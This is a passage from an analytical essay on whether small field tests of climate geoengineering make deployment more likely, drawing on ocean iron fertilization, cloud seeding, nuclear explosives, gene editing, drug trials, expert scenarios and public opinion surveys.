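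The opposite reading is that the experiments led to companies and eventually to an unauthorized release, and that only protests and regulation stopped things from going further. This would explain the patent application citing IronEx I, the end of Planktos and the long pause in experiments after LOHAFEX, but not why the earlier companies achieved so little. When GreenSea announced its demonstration in 2001, no law clearly prevented it from fertilizing the high seas, and governments did not intervene for several years. The official carbon market did not accept credits from ocean fertilization, so GreenSea had little to sell. The rules also failed to prevent the 2012 release, and Yoon and colleagues even suggest that scientists' inaction may encourage others to go ahead illegally.

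The experiments probably gave governments another reason to consider alternatives to iron fertilization, but made it easier for entrepreneurs to present iron as a product. Companies carried out four known releases, counting the two in the Gulf of Mexico separately, and the experiments probably made at least some of them more likely. But these companies couldn't afford to fertilize a large part of the ocean, while a determined government might have managed it. So for the first two decades, the experiments probably reduced the overall chance of deployment, though by less than Bodansky and Parker suggest, because the models would have discouraged governments anyway.

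### A larger trial in the Pacific

Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions (ExOIS), a nonprofit group of researchers, now wants to resume field experiments. Buesseler, who leads the group's paper, worked on the experiments of the early 2000s. The proposed site is in the northeast Pacific, about 260 km from a long-established ocean monitoring station.

The planned trials seem to have shrunk. ExOIS (2023) called for studies larger than 10,000 square km and lasting a year or more. Scientific American reported in 2024 that trials might cover up to 10,000 square km and start as soon as 2026. Buesseler and colleagues now propose to fertilize between 900 and 2,500 square km with 10 to 50 tonnes of iron and to follow the bloom for several months. But they would still study about 10,000 square km to compare the patch with untreated water, so part of the apparent reduction may come from comparing the fertilized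 area with the total study area.

The smallest version of the trial would use two and a half times as much iron as LOHAFEX on three times the area, but even the largest would be far smaller than a deployment. Buesseler and colleagues expect each atom of iron to remove at least 1,000 to 10,000 atoms of carbon from the surface water. At those ratios, removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would take between 130,000 and 1.3 million tonnes of iron, at least 2,500 times as much as the largest version of the trial. It would take more iron if some of the carbon returned to the surface.

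Foundations, nonprofit groups and two US government science agencies have supported the researchers' work. ExOIS says it is not seeking carbon credits, and its slides now date the field work to 2027 or 2028. It needs an EPA permit but is not publicly known to have one. In September 2026 Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research* (2026) announced an international group that would coordinate iron research and set common standards. Opponents are organizing too. HOME Alliance's *A call to reject marine geoengineering and protect oceans at COP31* (2026) urged governments at November's climate summit in Turkey to uphold the moratorium.

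In the ExOIS plan, Buesseler and colleagues propose using the same iron sulfate as earlier teams, partly because this "offers a precedent for obtaining the first high seas permits". The EPA has never used its ocean-dumping law to permit a release on the high seas, so a permit for this trial would set a precedent for the next applicant.

### Seventeen years without an experiment

Scientists have not run a large iron experiment since LOHAFEX in early 2009. This long gap counts against the strongest claims about institutional momentum. But the iron experiments had no permanent program with its own staff and budget, and separate teams had to find money and a ship for each voyage.

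The gap is weaker evidence of what would have happened without opposition. Scientists were already calling for larger and longer experiments in 2008, and the fear of bad publicity that Yoon and colleagues describe helped to keep them from going to sea. There may have been momentum toward larger experiments that protest stopped.

Knowledge and people from before the gap also carried over. The new ExOIS plan depends on what the earlier teams learned about delivering iron and tracking a patch, and without their work ExOIS would probably have to start with something closer to IronEx I. Margaret Leinen helped write the principles that ExOIS, a noncommercial project, follows. She was once chief science officer of Climos, a company that hoped to sell carbon credits from iron fertilization but never fertilized the ocean.

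The revival stems mainly from developments that the iron experiments did not cause. Buesseler and colleagues point to worsening climate damage, the need to remove billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the money flowing into carbon removal. The old tests seem to have done little to create the new demand, but they allow researchers to respond to it with a much larger first step.

The earlier results are also part of the case for a bigger trial. By 2009, Strong and colleagues had concluded that scientists knew enough to rule out iron fertilization as a climate measure, though they supported small experiments to study how the ocean works. Buesseler and colleagues reply that the experiments were too small and short to settle the question. They may be right, but researchers could say the same about almost any small test with disappointing results.

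ExOIS says its paper does not advocate large-scale deployment, but a timeline on a poster by ExOIS (2024) runs from laboratory tests through pilot field tests to iron fertilization "at scale". Buesseler and colleagues propose stopping if they cannot track the patch or reliably measure the sinking carbon, if oxygen falls too far, or if toxins or other greenhouse gases build up. They do not set a minimum amount of carbon that must reach the deep sea, so a trial that caused no harm and accurately measured a very small benefit could pass all of these checks.

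## What followed early tests of cloud seeding, nuclear explosives and gene editing

### Choosing cases fairly

Climate interventions have a short history, so people on both sides also argue from older technologies, and they tend to pick examples that support their view. McKinnon compares geoengineering research to the nuclear arms race. Callies, in his article for the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment, cites failed drugs and the nuclear weapons South Africa gave up. Bodansky and Parker cite iron fertilization and a decade of British climate policy, though the British example looked much weaker four years later.

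A fairer method is to choose cases by how they began, for example by listing every technology that reached a first outdoor test or human trial in the 1950s and only then finding out which ones came into use. Such a list is hard to compile because people forget abandoned technologies, which lack the customers, manufacturers and regulators who keep writing about technologies in use. The only remaining sources may be some reports and a few retired engineers.

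Historians can greatly overestimate how often tests lead to use if they forget failed technologies more often than successful ones. Suppose engineers tested 100 technologies and 10 came into use. If historians remember nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 that failed, half of the technologies they remember will have come into use, compared with a tenth of all those tested.

Cloud seeding, nuclear explosives and gene editing are all famous cases, so they can't show how often a test leads to use. They can help explain why it happens if we ask the same questions about each: what people tested, what followed, what drove or stopped it, how closely it resembles an attempt to change the climate, and what would have happened without the test.

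### Rainmaking before the proof

Cloud seeding is the closest of these technologies to sunlight reflection because it also releases particles into the air. Many clouds contain droplets that stay liquid well below freezing. Seeders add dry ice or tiny crystals of silver iodide, which makes some of the droplets freeze, and the ice may grow heavy enough to fall as snow or rain.

Vincent Schaefer, a researcher at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, discovered the effect in a freezer in July 1946. That November he scattered a few pounds of dry ice from a small plane into a cloud over Massachusetts. Snow fell from the cloud but evaporated before reaching the ground.

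According to Invention & Technology's *Weather On Demand*, his colleague Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, concluded from this work that seeding could turn a light shower into a deluge and change weather patterns over large areas, which angered meteorologists. In February 1950, when New York City was short of water, a visitor from the city met Langmuir, and within a week they announced that New York would consider seeding. The city went ahead, and resort owners in the Catskill Mountains sued because they feared that rain would drive away their guests, but a judge refused to stop the flights. By the early 1950s, commercial seeders were working over roughly a tenth of the United States.

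Drought explains the demand for rainmaking, and desperate towns had paid rainmakers long before 1946, but none of those rainmakers had a method that scientists took seriously. The General Electric tests probably made a very large difference, because without them an industry seeding clouds with silver iodide would hardly have existed by 1950.

Convincing evidence on cloud seeding came much later. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes extensive federal research after the 1940s. In 1978 the federal government spent about $68 million (in 2024 dollars) on weather modification. The results were still inconclusive by the 1980s, and the government cut the funding, but states, water districts and power companies kept seeding clouds.

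Water districts had a sensible reason to pay for cloud seeding without proof that it worked. Suppose a season of seeding costs $1 million and would bring water worth $10 million if it succeeded. Even a 15% chance of success would justify the expense, since the expected benefit is $1.5 million. Inconclusive results can therefore discourage an agency that is funding research without deterring a customer who wants water.

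A government might reason the same way about stratospheric injection, which is cheap compared with the damage from severe warming, and go ahead even if a long test left the effect on rainfall uncertain. However, the water district risks little except its money, while a government that guessed wrong could harm other countries.

### Hurricanes and the Ho Chi Minh Trail

GE worried about lawsuits, so the US military took over the outdoor flights in 1947 under the name Project Cirrus. That October, according to FOX6's *Change the weather?*, a project crew dropped about 180 pounds of dry ice into the outer clouds of an Atlantic hurricane. Within a day the storm turned sharply west and struck Georgia. Langmuir thought the seeding had caused the turn. Meteorologists later found that the storm had begun to turn before the flight, and that a hurricane in 1906 had taken a similar path.

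The government did not seed another hurricane for more than a decade. Project STORMFURY then ran from 1962 to 1983 but seeded only a few storms, partly because its rules excluded any that might soon reach land. When the United States proposed moving the project to the western Pacific, China and Japan objected. According to GAO, the scientific reasons for ending hurricane seeding were that researchers couldn't distinguish its effects from natural changes in the storms, and that hurricanes contained too little supercooled water and too much natural ice for the method to work.

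In this case, small tests gave people a reason to stop, as defenders of research would hope. But the project lasted two decades despite having few suitable storms, and it was easy to stop because it had no paying customers.

In Southeast Asia, by contrast, the US military went from testing cloud seeding to using it in war within six months. In October 1966 it carried out more than 50 trial seedings over a river valley in Laos, without consulting the Laotian government. Defense officials considered the trial a great success, and operations began the following March. They continued until July 1972, with more than 2,600 flights intended to wash out the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south. Journalists exposed the program in 1971 and 1972, and the Pentagon admitted it to the Senate in 1974.

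The Laos trial is the strongest example from weather modification of a small test leading to deliberate, large-scale use. The military had planned the trial to decide whether to begin operations, and officials cited its results when they asked for approval. Approval would have been much harder to get if none of the seeded clouds had produced rain. Few people were able to object, also because the work was secret.

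The exposure helped produce a treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977 and took effect in 1978. C2G's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* reports that 77 states have ratified it. They promise not to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The treaty's definition of environmental modification covers any deliberate manipulation of natural processes that changes the Earth's atmosphere, oceans or living things, so it would include hostile geoengineering.

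But ENMOD was adopted after the kind of use it was meant to prevent had already occurred, and it does not prohibit testing. It also expressly exempts peaceful uses. A government that cooled the planet for its own benefit and unintentionally disrupted a neighbor's rainfall would probably not violate it.

### An industry that customers can leave

In 2017, a little over seventy years after Schaefer's flight, scientists finally observed the whole process. In an Idaho experiment called SNOWIE, they used radar and aircraft to follow silver iodide as it formed ice and the ice fell on the mountains. National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026) reports that one 24-minute seeding run produced about 89 million gallons of water (340 million liters). Katja Friedrich, one of the scientists, said this was less than they had hoped. Estimates of the extra precipitation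 from seeding mountain clouds in winter still range from 0 to 20%.

The new evidence and a long drought have revived the cloud-seeding business. The New York Times' *As the West dries up* (2026) describes western states spending millions of dollars on seeding because they are desperate for water. Rainmaker, a company founded in 2023, uses drones instead of planes and says it produced 143 million gallons of water early this year. That is less than a six-thousandth of Arizona's normal annual entitlement from the Colorado River. Friedrich doubts Rainmaker's numbers and worries that people are overselling the technology because of the water crisis.

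Weather modification is still modest in scale in the United States. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) found that agencies in nine states spent or planned to spend at least $20 million in 2024. China reportedly spent about $2 billion between 2014 and 2021. In 2015 the World Meteorological Organization counted at least 50 countries with active programs.

Opposition to cloud seeding has grown too. By July 2025, three states had banned weather modification and legislators in 29 others had proposed some form of ban, including five states where seeding was under way. GAO thinks much of the public may not know how seeding differs from solar geoengineering. If so, fear of solar geoengineering is now threatening cloud seeding, which is 80 years old.

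After eighty years of cloud seeding, its sponsors remain free to stop. Governments often suspend their programs when the rain returns. The Central Arizona Project, which carries Colorado River water to Phoenix and Tucson, helped pay for seeding in other states. The Arizona Daily Star listed it among the agencies that vouched for the method while admitting the uncertainties. Last month the project's board voted to stop paying for seeding in Colorado and Utah (Hager, 2026, *Arizona water agency steps back from project to boost Colorado River snow*). The vote was narrow, and Focal News' *Arizona Water Agency Votes to End Funding for Colorado River Cloud Seeding* (2026) attributes it to doubts about measurable returns and to tension with the states upstream.

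A board can leave seeding this easily because a seeded cloud is gone within hours and stopping the flights does no harm. A stratospheric program would be similarly easy to stop in its early stages. After a few decades of strong cooling, however, stopping would cause termination shock, a risk no water board has faced when deciding whether to end seeding.

### From the desert to Hiroshima

American scientists exploded the first nuclear device in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. Three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days after that it dropped another on Nagasaki. The gap between a test and the result people feared was shorter here than in any other case.

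Yet the test had little to do with Hiroshima. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium in a simple design that nobody had ever exploded, because its designers were confident it would work and had no uranium to spare. A ship left San Francisco with its main parts only hours after the desert test. The Nagasaki bomb used the more complicated plutonium design that the scientists had tried in the desert. If the test had failed, the attack on Nagasaki would probably have come later or not at all.

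The wartime project, which employed around 130,000 people at its peak, also offers some evidence of institutional momentum. It began as an effort to build the bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience. Moral objections also had little effect on the decision to use the bomb, which is the kind of momentum Andow warns about. In June 1945 a group of project scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. An advisory committee recommended dropping it on Japan without warning. Still, the war with Japan gave the government a strong reason to continue, and it might have made the same decision without any momentum.

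The Soviet Union also began its bomb program before any American test. It started in 1943, after spies had reported on Western work and the physicist Georgy Flyorov had grown suspicious because American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Stalin greatly expanded the program after Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in 1949.

India and Pakistan provide better evidence that one country's test can cause another's. Pakistan had been able to build a bomb for years but had not exploded one. India tested nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan tested its own on May 28, despite American pressure and offers of aid. Pakistan's leaders would hardly have chosen that month if India had not tested. India's tests led a worried rival that already had a weapons program to test openly.

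Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason, and the threat of counter-geoengineering might restrain countries in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear weapon can be valuable to its owner without being used. Aircraft for stratospheric injection might bring some prestige or bargaining power while unused, but they would have to fly to produce any cooling.

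### Canals, gas wells and radioactive fuel

In 1957 the United States began Project Plowshare, a program to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Its supporters wanted to blast out harbors, a second Panama Canal and passages through mountains, and to release natural gas trapped in rock. The program carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. A 1962 test in Nevada left a crater almost 400 meters wide and about 100 meters deep.

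Project Plowshare's nuclear explosives worked, but nobody found a good use for them. In Alaska, the Iñupiat people of Point Hope and biologists who had studied the site opposed plans for a nearby harbor, and the government shelved the project in 1962. A treaty signed the following year banned explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, which made it much harder to dig a canal with nuclear explosives. Explosions in New Mexico and Colorado released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility sold it to customers. In 1974 Colorado's voters decided that any further nuclear explosion in the state would need their approval. The program ended in 1977.

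Like hurricane seeding, Project Plowshare shows that a program can continue for twenty years and still stop. It had a famous advocate, the physicist Edward Teller, as well as a large laboratory and a steady budget. But no customer needed it, because ordinary explosives and drilling could do most of the same jobs without radioactivity.

The American program for peaceful nuclear explosives never led to practical use, but the Soviet program did. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 of these explosives between 1965 and 1988, for uses that included mapping deep rock, putting out burning gas wells and creating a reservoir. The Soviet government controlled both the industries and the bombs, and it did not have to persuade local voters.

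American and Soviet programs had made the idea of a "peaceful nuclear explosion" familiar, which helped India use that label for its first nuclear test in 1974. Other countries can therefore adopt a program's stated purpose even when the original program fails. A government that wanted to begin cooling the planet could similarly call its early flights "research".

### South Africa's six bombs

Callies uses South Africa's nuclear weapons program to show that a country can develop a technology without deploying it. South Africa built its first device in 1979 and decided to dismantle its weapons about ten years later, not shortly after building a bomb, as Callies writes. By then it had six complete bombs and was working on a seventh.

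Whether this counts as stopping short of deployment depends on what deployment means for a nuclear weapon. South Africa never attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon, but its leaders planned to reveal their bombs in a crisis, first privately and then if necessary with a test, to make Western governments come to its aid. A country that holds finished weapons for that purpose is already using them as a deterrent. The equivalent in geoengineering would be a fleet of aircraft, fueled and loaded, waiting for an order, which would not reassure people who fear a slippery slope.

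South Africa's reasons for dismantling its bombs also weaken Callies's argument. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Many people suspect that the government also did not want to hand the bombs to the Black majority that would soon take power. The decision did not come from research showing that the bombs were dangerous, and the people who had approved the research controlled none of these factors.

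South Africa is also a rare exception. Ten states have built their own nuclear weapons, and it is the only one that has given them all up. Sweden would have been a better example. It studied nuclear weapons seriously after the Second World War and could probably have built them, but gave up the idea in the 1960s before it had any. By common counts, roughly thirty states have explored getting nuclear weapons, and about two thirds of them never built one. Most people have never heard of the Swedish program, as often happens with abandoned technologies.

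South Africa's nuclear program also shows that blocking a test is much less effective when the developer already trusts the design. The country began studying peaceful nuclear explosives in 1971 and had drilled test shafts in the Kalahari Desert by 1977. After a Soviet satellite spotted the site, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries pressed South Africa to abandon it. South Africa canceled the test but went on to build six bombs. It used a simple uranium design that did not need a test, the same type the United States had used at Hiroshima without testing it first.

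A government determined to start stratospheric injection is similarly unlikely to need a one-kilogram release first. Volcanic eruptions have already shown that sulfate cools the planet, so the government could skip small tests altogether.

### Asilomar and the rules that loosened

In 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

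They agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter safeguards for potentially more dangerous work. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They advised against doing a few experiments at all. The organizers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

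The NIH began to loosen the rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Drug regulators approved insulin from modified bacteria in 1982. On its face, this history fits the slippery-slope pattern, in which regulators first give cautious permission, then repeatedly relax the rules, and an industry soon develops.

However, the NIH had better reasons than habit for relaxing its rules. Laboratories had done many experiments with no known harm to anyone. Scientists had also tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. If the mice had fallen ill, the rules would surely have stayed strict for longer. By Andow's standard, the process was responding to the objections.

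Critics can fairly reply that biologists judged the safety of their own work, and that by 1977 universities and the new biotechnology companies were lobbying Congress against stricter laws. Good safety evidence and self-interest probably both influenced the outcome. Because the evidence was good, nobody can tell whether the lobbying would have succeeded with worse evidence.

The safeguards depended on keeping the organisms inside, so outdoor tests were disputed separately. Researchers in California had removed a gene from a common bacterium so that it no longer helped frost form on leaves. A lawsuit and local opposition delayed their field tests for several years. In April 1987 a company sprayed the bacteria on a strawberry patch, after vandals had pulled up many of the plants. The treatment seemed to reduce frost damage, but the modified bacteria never reached the market because regulation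 was costly and few growers wanted them. Genetically modified crops, whose first field tests came at about the same time, now cover around 200 million hectares. Farmers had a strong reason to buy the seed because it saved them money on weeding and insecticide.

Scientists could learn about recombinant DNA from thousands of separate laboratory experiments, each too small to hurt many people, but they cannot test the global climate's response to sunlight reflection that way. This difference matters a great deal for rules like Asilomar's.

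### From laboratory embryos to three children

Scientists at Asilomar could not edit human embryos, but CRISPR, invented in 2012, made it practical. It cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell changes the sequence when it repairs the cut. In 2015 a Chinese team used it on 86 human embryos that could never have developed into babies. Many of the edits failed or hit the wrong place. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it.

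In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies took a slightly softer position, saying that trials of embryo editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A third child was born later. He Jiankui told one of the committee's leaders that he believed he had met its conditions, but hardly anyone else agreed. This is an example of the precedent problem, because a scientist read conditions meant to limit embryo editing as permission for it.

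Three and a half years passed between the first published laboratory edits and the first births. Without the laboratory work, the births could not have happened by 2018. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* says that He Jiankui then spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time.

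Scientists called for a moratorium, and the World Health Organization and national academies wrote detailed guidelines. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, notes that the subject largely disappeared from the news when the pandemic began. No other births of gene-edited children are publicly known, so the reaction seems to have kept anyone else from doing the same for eight years.

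The limits on making gene-edited babies are now being challenged again. NPR (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had announced the first company openly planning to make them, and Undark (2026) counts three such startups. Tie's company closed in March, and that month she launched Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States under independent ethical review. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, she hopes to get around federal limits with state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments.

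The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot review trials involving edited embryos, which effectively bans them. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that another startup, Preventive, has therefore looked at countries such as the United Arab Emirates. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) found in September that the ban still stood and that Origin Genomics wanted the US to reconsider it.

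In June a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, which cuts only one of DNA's two strands, on human embryos not meant for pregnancy. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work at American universities. She thinks the Columbia study "opens the floodgates" to enhancement. Egli disagrees, saying that the method proved toxic to embryos and that only a medical need could justify that risk.

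Both of them can find support in the results. The embryos survived when the team delivered the editing tool as a protein but stopped developing when it used RNA, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to make a baby this way. But most of the edited embryos had cells with different genes. The study appeared in Nature in September, and IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) stresses its finding that early embryos are bad at repairing cuts through both strands of DNA, which is a strong reason not to repeat what He Jiankui did.

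The Hastings Center's *Off Target* argues that publicity before peer review normalized embryo editing by making it look safer and more inevitable than it is. That publicity can't have prompted the three startups, though, because they all existed before June. Opponents have also stayed organized. The cell therapy society ISCT (2025) called for a ten-year moratorium, and Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing both the dangers and a lack of medical need. Couples at risk can already test their embryos for most serious inherited diseases.

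Embryo editing resembles geoengineering in that one willing actor can break a limit that nearly everyone else accepts. But He Jiankui needed only a small team, a clinic and some volunteers. A free driver, meaning an actor that deploys geoengineering without others' agreement, would need a large fleet of aircraft and could not keep the project secret until it was finished.

### One drug in nine

Callies's other example is the drug industry, where he says only one compound in nine "makes it from research to development". He probably has the stages wrong. The drug researchers Ismail Kola and John Landis estimated in 2004 that about 11% of the drugs that large companies began testing in people, or one in nine, eventually won approval. Far fewer than one in nine of the compounds that chemists study in the laboratory reach a human trial.

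The corrected figure is more relevant to small tests, and less reassuring. Regulators will not approve a new drug without human trials, so a trial raises the chance of approval from close to zero to 11%. Most drugs fail, but each trial still makes use much more likely. People accept this because the trials mainly weed out drugs that are harmful or useless.

A company that loses one drug usually tries another for the same disease. If each has a one-in-nine chance and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of five will succeed is

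1 − (8/9)^5 ≈ 45%

For ten drugs, the figure is 69%. Stratospheric injection also has several candidates, including sulfur dioxide, calcium carbonate and silica. If one were shown to damage the ozone layer, attention might just shift to the next. But the outcomes would not be independent, because altered rainfall could rule out all of them at once.

The comparison with drugs is least fair in assuming that geoengineering has a similar regulator. Drugs fail so often partly because an agency with legal power demands evidence from treated and untreated patients before anyone can sell them. Callies himself says that drug failures show the value of such agencies, and he complains that geoengineering research has none. There is also no second Earth to leave untreated as a control. Without such an agency or a control, there is little reason to expect eight in nine geoengineering candidates to fail.

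### The conditions that mattered

| Case | Who wanted the result | Could they go ahead without the consent of people at risk? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud seeding for water | Cities, farmers, power companies | Usually | Spread widely |
| Cloud seeding in Southeast Asia | An army at war | Yes, in secret | Five years of use |
| Hurricane seeding | The US government | Not near land | Stopped |
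| Atomic bomb | A government at war | Yes | Used twice |
| Peaceful explosives, United States | A laboratory, but few customers | No | Stopped |
| Peaceful explosives, Soviet Union | State industries | Yes | More than 120 explosions |
| Recombinant DNA in laboratories | Researchers, drug companies | Mostly | Spread widely |
| Frost-preventing bacteria | Few growers | No | Stopped |
| Editing embryos for birth | One scientist, later some startups | Once | Three children, then none known |

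In every case that went from test to use, someone with enough money or authority to use the technology already wanted its expected results and could go ahead without persuading the people it might harm. War or drought often made the need feel urgent. Proof that the technology worked mattered less. New York seeded clouds on very weak evidence, and the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without a full test of its design.

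The programs that stopped had sponsors who could manage without them. Drillers had other ways to reach gas, growers had other ways to fight frost, and the US government could stop trying to modify hurricanes because it had no customers for the work. Opponents also had ways to challenge the programs, such as a lawsuit, a state vote or the objections of a neighboring country. Under these conditions, disappointing results helped end a program. Where the conditions were absent, as with cloud seeding in the 1980s, researchers lost their funding but users carried on. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so only after its government no longer wanted a nuclear deterrent.

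## What expert scenarios and public surveys show

### Sixteen experts and the next twenty years

One reply to the slippery-slope argument comes from a one-day workshop in London, where 16 experts tried to imagine the future of geoengineering in some detail (Bellamy and Healey 2018, *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?*). Eleven were British or worked for British organizations, mostly as officials, research funders or academics. Two of the others came from German research institutions, and one each from the Brazilian government, an Indian policy institute and an international environmental group.

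The participants worked in four groups of four. Each group discussed two of four techniques, so every technique got two separate scenarios. Two were stratospheric injection and marine cloud brightening. The other two remove carbon dioxide, either by burning plants for energy and burying the gas or by capturing it directly from the air. For each technique, a group drew a twenty-year timeline marking points where events might take a different course.

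Groups 3 and 4 considered stratospheric injection. Both expected research to continue for years, mainly on computer models and governance, and to speed up later if climate change did serious harm. In Group 3's scenario, progress depended on international agreement. Governments might agree directly on research and deployment, or they might agree on emission cuts first and then look for a stopgap until the cuts took effect. The group argued that more research would increase uncertainty rather than knowledge.

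Group 4 thought the dangers were serious enough to rule the technique out and doubted that anyone would use it, but still expected research to continue. It imagined a "coalition of the willing" forming around a specific goal, such as saving the Greenland ice sheet. It also worried that a country might act on its own. A small island state might release particles as an act of civil disobedience, or China could deploy at short notice because it already had an advanced weather modification program.

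Bellamy and Healey concluded from all eight scenarios that geoengineering research faces an "uphill struggle" and that governments should do more to encourage it responsibly. They did not dismiss the fear of a slippery slope, and recommended keeping the technologies flexible as they develop.

Bellamy and Healey's conclusion is about how hard progress will be, not how much a test would help. If deployment is hard to reach, a successful test might matter more, because the field could otherwise stall. They did not ask anyone to compare the chance of deployment with and without a test. The closest they came was a scenario for marine cloud brightening in which promising results push the technique forward and technical doubts end it.

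Less than half of the twenty years has passed, but some of the expectations can already be compared with events.

| What the groups expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stratospheric research stays mostly on computers and governance | Largely correct |
| An international agreement or a coalition of states drives the research | Neither exists, and research has grown anyway |
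| Governments encourage research by paying for it | True in Britain, but investors have also put $75 million into Stardust |
| Self-regulation is implausible | Stardust has published its own voluntary principles |
| Early cloud brightening might come from coastal communities in places such as California or Australia | Trials began in both, though Alameda stopped the Californian one and the Australian one protects coral |

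*Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025) lists 29 milestones in the politics and governance of sunlight reflection between 2006 and 2024. Thirteen date from 2023 and 2024, and none is a treaty. Some fit an uphill struggle, such as the end of SCoPEx and the first US state bills against the technology. Others involve two companies, Make Sunsets and Stardust, whereas companies play no part in Bellamy and Healey's account of either stratospheric scenario. The groups were right about several obstacles but missed companies as one of the main ways around them.

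A one-day workshop can reveal possibilities that a single author would overlook, but it can't show how likely they are. Only eight people, including a marine scientist and a Brazilian government legal official, discussed stratospheric injection, and the two groups disagreed about whether more research would be informative. A mostly British meeting is a poor guide to what the US or Chinese government would decide. Bellamy and Healey called for similar exercises in other countries, especially developing ones, and with members of the public.

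### Public support at each stage

Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*, surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries about each stage separately. On a scale from 1 (strictly reject) to 5 (fully support), average support was 3.73 for research using models and laboratories, 3.89 for small field trials and 3.70 for broad deployment.

Oddly, field trials were more popular than laboratory research. However, these averages cover ten techniques, and seven of them remove carbon dioxide, including tree planting, for which a laboratory stage makes little sense.

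*Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* (Baum, 2025) reports that 57% supported small field trials of stratospheric injection. Support for deploying it was 40% in high-income countries and 62% in middle-income ones. The survey covered 21 high-income and nine middle-income countries, so if each country counts equally, about 47% supported deployment, only about ten percentage points less than supported small trials.

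With such a small gap, public opinion would do little to stop a test from leading to deployment. But a test could also change fewer minds, since nearly half of respondents said they would accept deployment before any successful stratospheric test had taken place.

Other surveys find much less enthusiasm. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,076 people that found more opposition than support, even for research. A fifth of respondents thought it at least partly true that the US government was already modifying the atmosphere, and people who believe that will not see a kilogram-scale test as a first step.

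People who have more time to think seem to distinguish more sharply between the stages. In autumn 2025, 52 people from across Britain spent more than 17 hours discussing sunlight reflection and questioning 19 specialists. *Solar radiation modification: a public dialogue* (Hopkins Van Mil, 2026) reports that participants welcomed computer modeling, had mixed views on outdoor experiments, and gave limited support to large experiments and deployment. Many saw deployment as a last resort, and many wanted global governance in place before field trials began. The discussions drew mainly on four British modeling projects and did not cover outdoor experiments in depth, which may have made modeling seem like the natural stopping point.

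*What Europeans think about solar radiation modification*, the Centre for Future Generations' review of surveys from several European countries, also finds that many people distinguish between indoor and outdoor research. They often accept indoor research but want international agreement and oversight before outdoor experiments, especially larger ones. This distinction fits the pattern of protests against outdoor tests better than the small gaps in the 30-country survey do.

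### Opinions about an unfamiliar subject

According to Baum, 75 to 80% of people answering these surveys typically say they know little or nothing about sunlight reflection. Respondents read a short explanation and then rate a technology they may never have thought about. Baum and colleagues warn that the answers in the 30-country survey could be "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot because they were asked.

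The survey is also getting old. It ran from August to December 2022, before most people could have heard of Make Sunsets or Stardust, according to the dates in *Social attitudes towards climate interventions* (Sovacool, Fritz and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed five of the European countries. Each respondent had only 15 to 20 minutes to answer questions about climate change, several techniques, and the policies that might govern them.

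Differences between countries need similar care. Support was higher in the Global South, but people there were also younger on average, and when Baum and colleagues adjusted for each country's average age, the difference was no longer significant. People in some countries also tend to choose the extremes of a survey scale, while others prefer the middle, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may be a poor guide to what people would accept in practice.

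Support in a survey can also reflect resignation. *Public opinion about solar radiation management* (Contzen, Perlaviciute, Steg and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,248 members of the public and 4,583 students in 20 countries. On average, respondents expected mostly negative consequences but might still tolerate the technology as a last resort. Such people may agree to deployment in a questionnaire and then oppose the first government that proposes it, because they think other options remain.

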